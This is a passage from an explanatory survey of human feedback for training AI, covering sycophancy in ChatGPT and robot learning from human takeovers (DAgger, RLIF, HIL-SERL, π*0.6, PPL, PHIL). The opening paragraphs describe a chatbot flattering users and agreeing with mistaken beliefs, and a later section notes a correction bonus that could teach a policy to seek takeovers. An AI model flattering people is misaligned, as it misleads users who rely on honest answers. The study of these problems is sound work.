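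*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some users who recognized ChatGPT's flattery and then used it only for practical tasks. They stopped having the conversations in which they could have corrected it, so a developer who relies on corrections would get fewer from the people who had noticed the problem. Edits would work better when the flattery interferes with the user's task, such as a gushing sentence in an email to a colleague.

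Unlike users, expert reviewers have not been flattered, and they know how the model is supposed to behave. OpenAI's testers had studied the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models, which discourage sycophancy. Their warning that the model felt wrong was still a judgement, like the users' thumbs-up ratings, rather than an intervention. Who gave the feedback therefore mattered more here than the form it took.

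The form of supervision does affect what happens next. The testers' doubts did not stop the release, whereas editing the system prompt and rolling back the update changed what users received within days. Experts could also have edited replies to give OpenAI examples that were kind but honest, though this would have helped only if they had fixed the right problem. Some of OpenAI's testers had focused on tone, and they might have removed the exclamation marks and left the bad advice. Sycophancy is also hard to see in a single conversation, because agreeing with a user who is right looks the same. It is easier to detect by asking the same question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and checking whether the model agrees both times. Software can run that test without anyone rewriting a reply.

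Han and colleagues also found evidence that the form of a judgement matters fairly little. Using an older public dataset, they compared a reward model trained on pairs of replies with one trained on separate ratings of single replies. The model trained on ratings was only about 3% less accurate at ranking two replies. OpenAI therefore probably would not have solved its problem by asking users to compare two answers instead of giving one answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

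Changing who judges the replies might do more. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies, since someone with a mistaken belief will favour the answer that agrees with it. ChatGPT's users were in that position. Meta's paid annotators for Llama 2 were in a similar one, since they wrote their own prompts, though they presumably had less at stake in the answers. A developer could test the conjecture by having people who did not write the prompts judge the same conversations, but no one has yet reported doing so.

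Independent judges would not remove the bias entirely, because they may also prefer a supportive reply to a blunt one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that changes in a labeller's state can also distort the labels. Independent judges also lack the user's private knowledge.

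## Robots trained by human takeovers: from DAgger to π*0.6

Takeovers are a natural way to teach robots because someone watching a robot can usually see that it has dropped a shirt or jammed a peg, and can take the controls and fix the mistake, whereas people who chat with a flattering assistant may not notice that anything is wrong. There is also a mathematical reason to use takeovers, which is that the errors of a robot that only copies demonstrations can accumulate over a long task. A person can prevent this by correcting the robot in the situations it actually reaches.

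### How small errors accumulate

The rally car that Spencer and colleagues describe, which learned only from clean laps, drifts into situations for which it has no examples. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) set out how bad this can get in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose that a task has $T$ steps, that a bad step costs at most 1, and that the policy departs from the expert's choice with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert's demonstrations cover. Its total cost $J$ can then exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$:

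$$J_{\text{copy}} - J_{\text{expert}} \le T^2\epsilon$$

The policy has $T$ chances to go wrong, and each error can spoil as many as $T$ steps. A task that is twice as long can therefore go wrong four times as badly. Now suppose that the policy has the same error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations that it reaches by itself. The limit becomes

$$J_{\text{corrected}} - J_{\text{expert}} \le u\,T\epsilon$$

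where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles the rest of the task. This limit grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the quadratic limit is 100 mistakes, which is every single step, and the linear limit is one mistake if $u$ is 1. Real policies need not do as badly as the quadratic limit allows. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which the expected number of mistakes has an exact formula. A program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, and during training it always received the correct previous item. In use it has to rely on its own predictions, and it makes

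$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

mistakes on average. For 100 steps, that is about 29.

| Steps, at a 1% error rate | Quadratic limit | Exact number in the example | Linear limit with $u = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 | 1 |
| 200 | 400 | 76 | 2 |

The mistakes in the example almost quadruple between 10 and 20 steps. Later the growth slows, because the program's error rate levels off at one half.

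The linear limit is only useful if $u$ is small. If the expert can get the robot back on course within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is. But if one error can ruin everything that follows, as when a car goes over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before. Corrections therefore work best where mistakes are reversible, and somebody has to block irreversible mistakes before they happen.

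The two limits are also based on error rates measured in different places. A policy trained on demonstrations may be wrong 1% of the time on the expert's route and far more often off it. To bring the error rate off the route down to 1% as well, the developer needs training examples from the places the policy ends up.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the policy's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues collect such examples with a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

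1. An expert demonstrates the task, and a policy learns to imitate the demonstrations.
2. The policy attempts the task, and software records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert says what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. The software adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy, which goes back to the second step.

DAgger was tested on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space. A system trained only to copy a human expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 5 rounds of DAgger, the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. Each round used one lap, or about 1,000 examples. At five steering updates per second, 15 laps would take roughly 50 minutes of the expert's time.

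In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the policy trained to copy it often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed how to get free. DAgger's policies encountered these obstacles during training and learned how to handle them. They travelled about 3,000 units on average through stages roughly 4,250 long.

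DAgger helped much less in a handwriting test, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program read each word letter by letter and used each guess to help with the next, but the words averaged only about eight letters, and the previous guess was a small part of what the program used to recognise a letter. Accumulating errors matter most in long tasks where each action changes what comes next. Most robot work fits that description better than a single chatbot reply does.

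In DAgger's simplest form, the expert supplies the better action but doesn't change what the policy does, so the feedback is neither a preference label nor an intervention. It has to be on-policy, for much the same reason that Meta collected new comparisons for Llama 2 every week.

### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger's third step is awkward for people because an expert labeling a drive has to say how they would steer while the car goes somewhere else. In HG-DAgger, a human-gated version from 2019, the policy acts until the person decides to take over, and it later learns to imitate what the person did while in control. This is easier for the person and prevents the worst crashes during training.

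In HG-DAgger, the policy learns from the person's actions and not from its own successful stretches. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) criticise HG-DAgger for wasting the data the robot collects on its own. HG-DAgger also needs corrections worth copying, but the corrections in the *Q-OIL* study often were not.

Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a strong reference policy and used it to compare each corrective action with the best action available at that moment. The task would take about 3.2 times as long after a typical corrective action as after the best one, and 1.9 times as long after a typical action from a full demonstration. The robot made slower progress than the reference policy in 83% of the stretches under human control, and it moved further from the goal in 30%. The human's action was better than the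 one the robot had proposed in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

The eight participants knew how to operate robots remotely, but they worked in a simulator with two camera views and a 3D mouse. Professional operators with better controls would probably do better. Even so, the figures are a reason not to treat every takeover as an example of correct behavior.

### RLIF and HIL-SERL: learning without copying the person

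RLIF, a method by Luo and colleagues, avoids the problem by using the takeover as the training signal. The policy gets a negative reward for what it did just before the person stepped in, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to avoid behaviour that leads to takeovers. A passenger who can't drive could train a car this way, as long as they grab the wheel at the right moments.

RLIF therefore uses an intervention as a judgement, much like a thumbs-down. The usual argument for preference labels, that judging is easier than doing, also applies here, but the person has to judge during the drive.

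The method depends on people taking over for the right reason at the right time. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this by trying to predict when people would step in. One rule was based on the assumption that people react to a poor action, which Luo and colleagues used to simulate supervisors. It predicted 45% of the interventions, but only 11% of its predictions were correct. Random predictions, made as often as people intervened, were correct 8% of the time. A rule based on stalled progress predicted 61% of the interventions, and 17.5% of its predictions were correct.

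A penalty on the last action before a takeover will therefore often fall on an action that was fine. Reinforcement learning can pass some of the penalty back to earlier steps, but it needs more data to identify which of them caused the trouble. Even the better rule was usually wrong, so much of the timing of takeovers remains unexplained.

HIL-SERL (2025) makes fewer assumptions about the supervisor. It stores the robot's actions and the supervisor's corrections together, and the policy learns from both which actions lead to success, so a bad correction becomes another example of something that didn't work. In the version Teegavarapu and colleagues built, a classifier decides from camera images whether some tasks, such as putting a pen in a bowl, have succeeded. The supervisor first gives a few demonstrations with a 3D mouse, then watches the robot, takes over when it gets stuck and puts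 the objects back after each attempt.

Four people then supervised six training methods on two simulated tasks, for 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other. RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn the tasks in that time, while HG-DAgger made some progress despite the imperfect corrections. The test measures how quickly the methods learn from a small amount of experience, not how good they eventually become. It also comes from the *Q-OIL* paper, whose own method performed best.

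### Rewarding corrections without rewarding trouble

The reward bonus that *Q-OIL* gives for corrected moves could teach the policy to get into situations where a human has to take over. Reinforcement learning values a situation partly by the rewards that usually follow it, so a bonus earned during takeovers also raises the value of the situations just before them.

Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by keeping two estimates of how good an action is:

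$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{bonus}}(s,a) \approx r + b + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task itself, $b$ is the bonus for a corrected move and zero otherwise, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The policy follows the second estimate, but both estimates use the first, which contains no bonus, to predict future rewards. The bonus therefore raises the value of the corrected move but not of the mistake that came before it. In simulation, success stayed stable when the researchers varied the bonus fiftyfold, whereas with a single estimate it fell as the bonus grew.

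The researchers also used the method to improve large pre-trained robot models on two tasks that need both arms. In one, the robot puts a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. In the other, it pours coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. They compared *Q-OIL* with a method that imitates the corrections and uses reinforcement learning, but gives no bonus:

| Task and method | Time under human control during training | Full task completed |
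|---|---|---|
| Bottle, without bonus | 25.2% | 0% |
| Bottle, *Q-OIL* | 18.1% | 50% |
| Beans, without bonus | 23.8% | 30% |
| Beans, *Q-OIL* | 10.7% | 70% |

Takeovers in the bottle task fell from 36 to 17. These results are encouraging, but the tests were very small. The difference in success rates for the beans is between three successes in ten attempts and seven in ten.

### π*0.6: demonstrations, takeovers and practice

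Physical Intelligence (2025), a robotics company, used takeovers on a much larger scale to train $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$. This vision-language-action model is a network that receives camera images and a written instruction and produces the movements of a robot's arms. The company's announcement compares the training to learning to assemble boxes. A teacher first shows you the technique, then corrects your mistakes while you try it, and then you practise by yourself.

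π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) is first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks on many kinds of robot. It then learns one target task, such as making espresso, from further demonstrations. Next, the robot attempts the task repeatedly, sometimes unaided and sometimes with an expert operator who watches and takes over when something goes wrong. People record whether each attempt succeeded.

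A success label for a whole attempt doesn't say which movements were good. The developers therefore train a second network, the value function, to predict how the rest of an attempt will go. Every step costs one point, and a failed attempt costs a large additional penalty. If success is certain, the predicted value $V$ is simply minus the number of steps still to go. The score of an action, called its advantage, is

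$$A = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at each of the next $N$ steps and $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. Suppose that the value function expects 1,000 more steps to fold a shirt. Fifty steps later it expects 900. The robot has spent 50 points and saved 100, so the advantage is +50. If it had crumpled the shirt and now needed 1,200 steps, the advantage would be $-50-1{,}200+1{,}000 = -250$.

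Software compares each advantage with a threshold for the task and adds a short text tag to the training example that marks the movement as positive or negative. The model learns from both kinds, so failed attempts are useful too. When the robot is working, it always receives the positive tag and produces the kind of movement that had that tag in training. The developers tag every human correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts.

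This last choice is hard to reconcile with the evidence on the quality of corrections. In the version presented at a robotics conference in July 2026, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that operators cannot guarantee the best action and that taking over can disrupt the task. They consider corrections useful for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it would not find alone. The robot then improves the details through practice, including speed, which a person can hardly teach by stepping in only after mistakes.

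Training on the robot's own attempts and the takeovers more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts, one of the most difficult items. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

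Takeovers were not equally important everywhere. Amin and colleagues give details for three tasks, each with two rounds of practice:

| Task | Attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 unaided | 50% more successes per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 600 unaided, 360 with takeovers | Twice as many successes per hour, after a drop in the first round |
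| Folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 unaided | 97% success |

Once demonstrations had taught the robot the basics, it improved at folding from practice and success labels alone. A success label applies to one attempt rather than comparing two, but it has the same practical advantages as a preference label. On T-shirts and shorts, a model trained on demonstrations and corrections did worse than one also trained on unaided practice. Amin and colleagues found that the relative value of corrections and practice varied between tasks, and that using both generally worked best.

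This is strong evidence that takeovers can be part of a system that does useful work, but it does not show how much they contribute per hour of human time. The company also tested each robot in the setting where it had practised. The training method mattered as well as the data. When the researchers used two established reinforcement learning methods on the same data, the robot completed far fewer tasks per hour.

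### The person who has to watch

The main objection to takeovers is that they need one attentive person per robot. According to Cai and colleagues, the supervisor has to follow the whole training process, foresee mistakes and react immediately when the robot is in danger. A labeller, by contrast, can compare recordings from a hundred robots without being near any of them.

The published figures understate the supervisor's burden. In the bottle task, a person controlled the robot for 18% of its training steps with *Q-OIL*, but the supervisor also had to watch during the other 82% and reset the bottle and backpack between attempts. If supervisors have to stay for the whole session anyway, halving the time at the controls saves less than a tenth of their time.

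We can roughly estimate the hours for $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ from the number of attempts at assembling a box, which had a time limit of 600 seconds. If all 360 attempts with takeovers had lasted that long, an operator would have spent 60 hours watching in each round. The 600 unaided attempts would have taken another 100 hours of robot time, but people only had to reset the scene and judge the result. Amin and colleagues list the takeovers, resets and labels, all of which require human work, as limits of their system.

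As a policy improves, it needs fewer takeovers. Physical Intelligence has published results from Weave, a partner company that supplies robots to customers. Adding Weave's data to the early training of $\pi_{0.6}$, the model on which $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ builds, halved the number of interventions per load of laundry. This means less work for whoever has to step in, but someone who has to watch the entire load mostly just waits longer between mistakes. The same pattern led to the high total for blocking in the 2017 cost formula.

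But that formula assumed the supervisor had to catch every mistake. The operators at Physical Intelligence were teaching the robot, so they did not need to coach every attempt.

The cost also depends on who is watching. A company that trains robots in a laboratory pays for every hour of supervision, but a driver using an assistance system has to watch the road anyway, so the takeovers cost the developer almost nothing. This advantage disappears once the system is good enough for the driver to stop watching, though by then it should need less correction.

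### Calling a person only when needed

If software could tell when a robot needed help, the supervisor could do something else or look after several robots. Earlier methods such as Ensemble-DAgger and Thrifty-DAgger train several copies of the policy and call the supervisor when the copies' actions differ too much. Christiano and colleagues similarly used differences between reward models' predictions to choose which Atari clips to show people.

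Cai and colleagues show how this can fail in simulated driving. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the copies did not disagree enough to trigger a request for help, although the human supervisor thought one was needed. Later in training, software with the same fixed threshold requested help on a bend that the policy could already handle.

Their own method, AIM, predicts whether a supervisor would want to intervene. For some runs, the supervisor first watches and takes over as usual. A network then learns to give a score of −1 to the supervisor's actions and +1 to policy actions that clearly differ from them. It also learns to give higher scores to actions that tend to lead to such disagreements later, so that the software can call the supervisor before a mistake happens. The software calls when the score passes a threshold and returns control once the policy proposes nearly the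 same action as the supervisor. The calls become rarer as the policy learns to act like the supervisor. In simulated driving and simple grid worlds, Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over Thrifty-DAgger in how much human takeover the method needs and how efficiently it learns.

Measuring disagreement with the supervisor may trigger too many requests for help on physical tasks with several good solutions, such as grasping an object from either side. Measuring stalled progress might suit these tasks better, since people also seem to respond to stalls.

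Calls for help also have to come at convenient times if one person is to supervise several robots. Suppose five robots each need a person 18% of the time, as in the bottle task, and their problems are unrelated. One person would have enough time to help all five, but two or more would need help at the same moment about 22% of the time. A robot folding laundry can stop and wait, but a car on a motorway can't, and if its software fails to notice a danger, there may be nobody watching to correct it.

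Robots per supervisor would therefore be a more useful measure of scalability than the number of takeovers. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that evaluations report the rate of human intervention, along with the number of physical interactions and safety incidents. An intervention rate leaves out the hours spent waiting and resetting. To compare takeovers with labels fairly, researchers would have to count all the human time each method needs to reach the same performance. They would also have to test whether supervisors stay alert when a robot goes an hour without a mistake.

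## Turning takeovers into preference pairs: Predictive Preference Learning and PHIL

Takeovers use up a supervisor's time, so developers want to learn as much as they can from each one. When a person takes the wheel, HG-DAgger trains the policy to imitate what the person does. But the policy had also proposed an action, which the person overrode. Software can store the two actions as a preference pair, with the human's action marked as better, and train the policy on many such pairs with a loss much like the direct preference loss. This is not a preference label in the strict sense, because the person still has to produce the better action, but nobody has to compare recordings afterwards.

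When a person takes over, the robot stops following its own plan, so nobody sees what it would have done next. One method therefore predicts the robot's path, and another keeps running the policy to get its plans while the person is in control.

### A preview of the next second

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, worked mainly with a simulated car in heavy traffic. They had two complaints about earlier takeover methods. The supervisor constantly has to guess what the car is about to do, and each correction teaches the policy only about the moment at which it was made, so the car may repeat the mistake a few steps later. Their method, PPL, works as follows:

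1. The policy proposes a steering angle and an acceleration.
2. Software predicts where the car will be at each of the next 10 steps, about one second, if it keeps repeating that action. It draws the path on the screen in green dots if the path is safe and in red dots if it leads to a crash.
3. The driver looks at the path and either lets the car continue or takes over with a gamepad.
4. While the driver steers, the software keeps asking the policy what it would do, and records both actions.

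The prediction can be crude. In one version, the software used simple vehicle physics and assumed all other traffic stood still. The car trained this way succeeded on 78% of test drives, compared with 81% when the software used the full simulator.

### Copying one correction onto later states

Suppose the car is heading straight for a parked lorry and the driver steers left. The software records that steering left was better than going straight at that moment. It also records the same preference for each of the next $L$ positions the car was predicted to reach by going straight, on the assumption that steering left would still be better there. Cai and colleagues call $L$ the preference horizon. With $L=4$, each step of human driving produces five pairs, one for the real situation and four for predicted ones, so a ten-step takeover produces 50.

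The copies fill a gap that the preview creates. A driver who sees the danger early steers away early, so the training data contain no examples of a car close to the lorry. The policy may still end up there when it drives alone.

The policy learns from the pairs and from the driver's actions at the same time:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(a_h\mid\tilde s)-\beta\log\pi(a_n\mid\tilde s)\big)\;-\;\log\pi(a_h\mid s)$$

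Here $a_h$ is the human's action, $a_n$ is the policy's, $s$ is a situation in which the human actually drove, and $\tilde s$ is any situation in the preference pairs, real or imagined. Training averages each term over its own data. The first term is the direct preference loss without a reference policy. It constrains only the ratio between the two actions' probabilities, so a policy could satisfy it while making both actions rare. The second term is ordinary imitation, which prevents this.

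Cai and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using a program in place of the human driver:

| What the policy learns from | Successful test drives |
|---|---|
| Both terms | 81% |
| Imitation of the driver only | 42% |
| Imitation of the copied corrections | 36% |
| Pairs with a random action as the rejected one | 38% |
| Preference pairs only | 4% |

Imitating the copied corrections was worse than ignoring the imagined situations, presumably because the car is already closer to the lorry in those situations and has to turn more sharply than the driver did. But turning left is still better than going straight, and the comparison relies only on that. The standard direct preference loss did about as well as the researchers' version, while two other preference losses reached only 32% and 35%.

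### How long the preference horizon should be

The researchers prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the human:

$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi)\le\frac{U}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon+4(\beta M+\log 2)\,\delta_{\text{pref}}}{2\beta}+\frac{\beta M^2}{8}}+2\,\delta_{\text{dist}}\right)$$

$J$ is the total reward that a policy can expect, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. $U$ and $M$ limit how much the choice of action can change the value of a situation and the logarithm of an action's probability. The other three quantities are errors:

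- $\epsilon$ is how much worse the trained policy scores on the preference loss than the human's own policy would.
- $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ is the difference between the situations in the preference pairs and those the trained policy gets into.
- $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ is the difference between the copied pairs and the pairs the software would have recorded if the human and the policy had both acted in the imagined situation.

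A longer horizon covers more of the risky situations that the policy may reach, which should reduce $\delta_{\text{dist}}$. But it also applies the correction to situations less like the one in which the driver made it, which increases $\delta_{\text{pref}}$, so the best horizon balances the two errors.

The limit is on the distance to the human's performance, however good or bad that is, and it stays above zero even with perfect data because the term $\beta M^2/8$ remains. $L$ does not appear in the formula, so the researchers had to find it by experiment. In the driving task, success rose as $L$ increased from 2 to 4 and eventually fell with longer horizons, so the best horizon was only about 0.4 seconds. They also used 4 for a robot arm that wipes a whiteboard, and 6 for one that places a metal ring over a peg.

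### Results in driving and manipulation

Five students with driving licences and video game experience supervised the simulated car, after practising until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. In the other tests, a trained program acted as the expert. The table compares PPL with PVP, an earlier method that two of the three researchers had helped to develop. Like PPL, PVP uses both the human's action and the rejected one. It trains a value function to rate the human's action highly and the rejected one poorly, but it doesn't copy corrections onto predicted states.

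| Task and supervisor | Method | Steps under expert control | All training steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, people | PPL | 2,900 | 10,000 | 76% |
| Driving, people | PVP | 4,900 | 10,000 | 46% |
| Driving, program | PPL | 1,200 | 6,000 | 80% |
| Driving, program | PVP | 2,500 | 10,000 | 56% |
| Wiping, program | PPL | 200 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Wiping, program | PVP | 2,300 | 4,000 | 58% |
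| Placing the ring, program | PPL | 48,000 | 200,000 | 51% |
| Placing the ring, program | PVP | 49,000 | 200,000 | 35% |

A driving session with a person took 12 minutes, and the person was at the controls for about three and a half of them. PPL reduced human effort most in the wiping task. In the ring task it saved almost no effort but learned more from the same amount of help. In the driving tests with a program as the expert, the program used the same rule, based on the predicted path, to decide when to take over for every method, so the preview can't explain PPL's advantage in those tests.

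Cai and colleagues did not test HG-DAgger. The most similar method they tested, IWR, also imitates human corrections and reached 23% with human drivers. All of these experiments took place in simulation.

### PHIL: a preview in the workspace

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a real robot arm with a method called PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop). It is hard to judge a gripper's distance and direction on a flat screen, so the operator wears a headset that draws the gripper's predicted path in the actual workspace. A blue line and a red line show where the two fingertips will go, and the distance between them shows whether the gripper will be open or closed.

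The policy plans 30 steps at a time, which is 1.5 seconds of movement. The robot carries out the first 10 steps, and the policy then makes a new plan. If the operator doesn't like the previewed movement, they hold down a trigger and guide the arm with a hand controller. Meanwhile, the policy keeps planning from the arm's current position, and the headset shows each plan, but the robot doesn't follow it. When a plan looks right, the operator releases the trigger and the policy takes over again.

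The software pairs each rejected plan with the 30 steps the robot carried out from the same moment. Both start from the same real position, so the software doesn't have to copy a correction into an imagined situation. The plan displayed when the operator releases the trigger counts as accepted and produces no pair.

Suppose a takeover begins just as the policy makes a plan and lasts 60 steps, or three seconds. The policy makes six plans in that time, which give five pairs:

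| Plan made at step | Operator's verdict | Executed steps paired with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rejected | 0–29 |
| 10 | Rejected | 10–39 |
| 20 | Rejected | 20–49 |
| 30 | Rejected | 30–59 |
| 40 | Rejected | 40–69 |
| 50 | Accepted | None |

The fifth executed movement continues for ten steps after the operator lets go, so the policy supplied a third of the "human" correction. With $L=4$, PPL would turn 60 steps of human control into 300 pairs, 240 of them about imagined situations. PHIL produces far fewer pairs, and may produce none from very short takeovers, but each pair compares whole movements that begin from a real situation.

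Many robot policies, including the diffusion policy used here, produce movements by gradually removing noise, which makes the probability of a particular movement hard to calculate. Jiang and colleagues therefore replace the probabilities in the preference loss with $\ell$, the error used in the policy's ordinary imitation training. For a rejected plan $A^-$ and an executed movement $A^+$, the loss is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\ell(A^-)-\ell(A^+)]\big)$. It falls as the policy's error on the executed movement decreases relative to its error on the rejected plan. The policy also continues to imitate the original demonstrations.

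### What the preview and the preference loss each contribute

Jiang and colleagues tested four household tasks, such as folding a towel and putting a carrot into a pot. They collected five correction episodes for each condition and tested every trained policy 25 times. On average, the diffusion policy succeeded 44.0% of the time with HG-DAgger and 70.3% with PHIL. With a pre-trained vision-language-action model, the figures were 57.8% and 76.9%.

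These comparisons change two things at once, because HG-DAgger learned from takeovers without a preview. A further test with the diffusion policy separates them, using the smallest number of demonstrations. The averages over the four tasks are:

| Corrections collected | Imitation, as in HG-DAgger | Preference loss, as in PHIL |
|---|---|---|
| Without the preview | 37% | 31% |
| With the preview | 40% | 54% |
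| Two episodes with it, three without | 52% | 12% |

Without corrections, the average was 16%. Each average covers 100 attempts, so chance alone could easily produce a ten-point difference between two of them.

The gain in success came from combining the preview with the preference loss. The preview made little difference when the policy only imitated the corrections, and the preference loss did not help when the operator had no preview. The loss may not have helped there because an operator without a preview often steps in after something has gone wrong, so the executed movement starts with a recovery, such as backing away from the pot. The preference loss would then teach the policy to prefer backing away to moving forward.

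The last row of the table is a problem for PHIL because plain imitation of mixed corrections did about as well as the full method, while the preference loss on the same data left the policy slightly worse than before. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of mixing depends on the loss, but they do not explain why the preference loss did so poorly. This matters outside the laboratory because people would probably correct some mistakes early and others late, even with a headset.

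The preview had a clearer effect on how the robot moved. Robots trained by HG-DAgger on corrections without a preview often made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, 214 times in 120 successful attempts. With previewed corrections, there were 21. But a robot also needs to learn to recover from real errors, just as the rally car needed to learn how to get out of a skid, and corrections made before a mistake give it fewer examples of recovery. That may be why imitation worked best with a mixture of the two kinds of correction.

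### Choosing the rejected action

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) use takeovers without forming pairs in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*. They argue that it is hard to get both a good and a bad action from the same situation on a robot, because a movement cannot be undone and tried again. Their software instead marks the ten steps before each takeover as undesirable and the other actions as desirable. The policy then learns to make undesirable actions less probable and desirable ones more probable.

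On four simulated tasks, this raised average success from 40.5% to 48%, while imitating the same data gave 39%. When a real robot had to fit a square part onto a rod, success rose from 65% to 85% over 20 trials, and imitation brought no improvement.

The researchers also tried the standard direct preference loss, with rejected actions made by adding random noise to the policy's own actions. Success fell to 37%. PPL also did badly with random rejected actions, so the policy apparently has to train on mistakes it would really make. PHIL shows that real pairs are possible as long as the policy keeps planning during the takeover.

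Marking the last ten steps as bad has the same weakness as RLIF, because those actions may have been fine. PPL and PHIL reduce this problem by instead recording what the policy proposes during the takeover. They can still reject good actions. If an operator holds the trigger a little longer to finish grasping a lemon, any good plan the policy proposes in that time is also labeled as rejected.

### When the human's action is not better

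PPL assumes that the expert always knows the best action and carries it out accurately, which Cai and colleagues list as a limitation. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the fully trained policy chose actions worth at least as much as the human's in situations where people had intervened. In a pair recorded late in training, when the policy is already good, the action marked as preferred may therefore be the worse one.

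Such errors don't average out as a labeller's careless mistakes do, because the human's action in a takeover is always labelled as the preferred one. If an operator habitually takes a clumsy route to a drawer handle, that route will be labelled as better in every pair.

This finding may matter less for PHIL because it concerns the estimated values of single actions, while PHIL compares 1.5-second movements. A small detour may look bad at one instant and still lead to a good grasp. A preview may also help people take over at better moments. Neither possibility has been tested directly. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) points out that even people who know the job well make mistakes. It presents SiLRI, which learns from interventions without assuming that they are optimal everywhere, and reports that SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL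 needed.

The assumption that a correction stays right in later situations seems safer, as long as the horizon is short. Steering left stays right for a few tenths of a second, but closing a gripper may be right at one moment and too early or too late the next, so the horizon probably has to suit the task.

### Interventions as reference signals

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, use a task reward to correct bad interventions. Their robot learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward when a classifier recognises from camera images that it has succeeded. A second training term uses the human's action and the rejected one only as reference points, pulling the policy's action towards the former and away from the latter by an amount that depends on the situation.

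A small network called the gate sets that amount. Where a person has intervened, training moves the gate towards

$$g(s)=\sigma\big(Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,a)\big)$$

where $Q$ estimates how good an action is for the task and $a$ is the action that the policy would choose now. If the human's action is better by 1, the target is 0.73. It falls to 0.5 when the two are equally good and to 0.27 when the policy's action is better by 1. The human's influence therefore weakens as the policy improves, but doesn't vanish. In situations where nobody intervened, training pushes the gate towards zero.

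The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm, without human help after training:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

When the operator only moved the arm away from danger, instead of guiding it back towards a good path, success in the sandbag task fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL and from 66% to 30% with SiLRI, which partly imitates the corrections. Rough corrections therefore seem to reduce success less when a system learns by comparing actions than when it learns by copying the corrections.

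With the preference term alone and no task reward, the robot pressed the bell successfully only 34% of the time. A gate fixed at 0.5 raised this to 76% when the task reward was included. A gate trained towards a constant 0.5 in every intervention reached 100%, the same as the full method, but was slower at the task. So estimating who is right helped less than letting the gate ignore the human where there had been no intervention.

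This protection requires a way to recognise success. PPL uses no task reward, so it has no way to detect during training that the person was wrong.

### Do preference labels burden people more?

Cai and colleagues argue that collecting enough good preference labels for real-time control places a considerable burden on experts, despite the labels' reputation for being easy to collect. They write that RLHF and direct preference methods need extensive labelling in this setting, and that the labels are subjective and noisy. In their driving task, the car makes about ten decisions a second. Someone who prefers one recorded drive to another doesn't identify which decisions were wrong, whereas a driver who takes over corrects the car when it needs help.

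The 12-minute training session gives some support to Cai and colleagues' claim. The 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected for each simulated robot task would take 35 to 58 minutes at 3 to 5 seconds each. But the tasks were different, and the people who compared clips did not need to be able to control the robot. Cai and colleagues did not test any method in which people compare recordings, so their claim rests on earlier work rather than their own measurements.

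Their count of human effort also includes only the steps the driver controls, which leaves out the 71% of the session in which the driver only watches. The preview is meant to make watching less tiring, but the count doesn't measure that.

The claim is most convincing for tasks that people already know how to do and that a policy can learn in minutes. At ten steps a second, a person would have to watch for more than five and a half hours to cover the ring task's 200,000 training steps, slightly longer than the contractors spent comparing clips of an Atari game.

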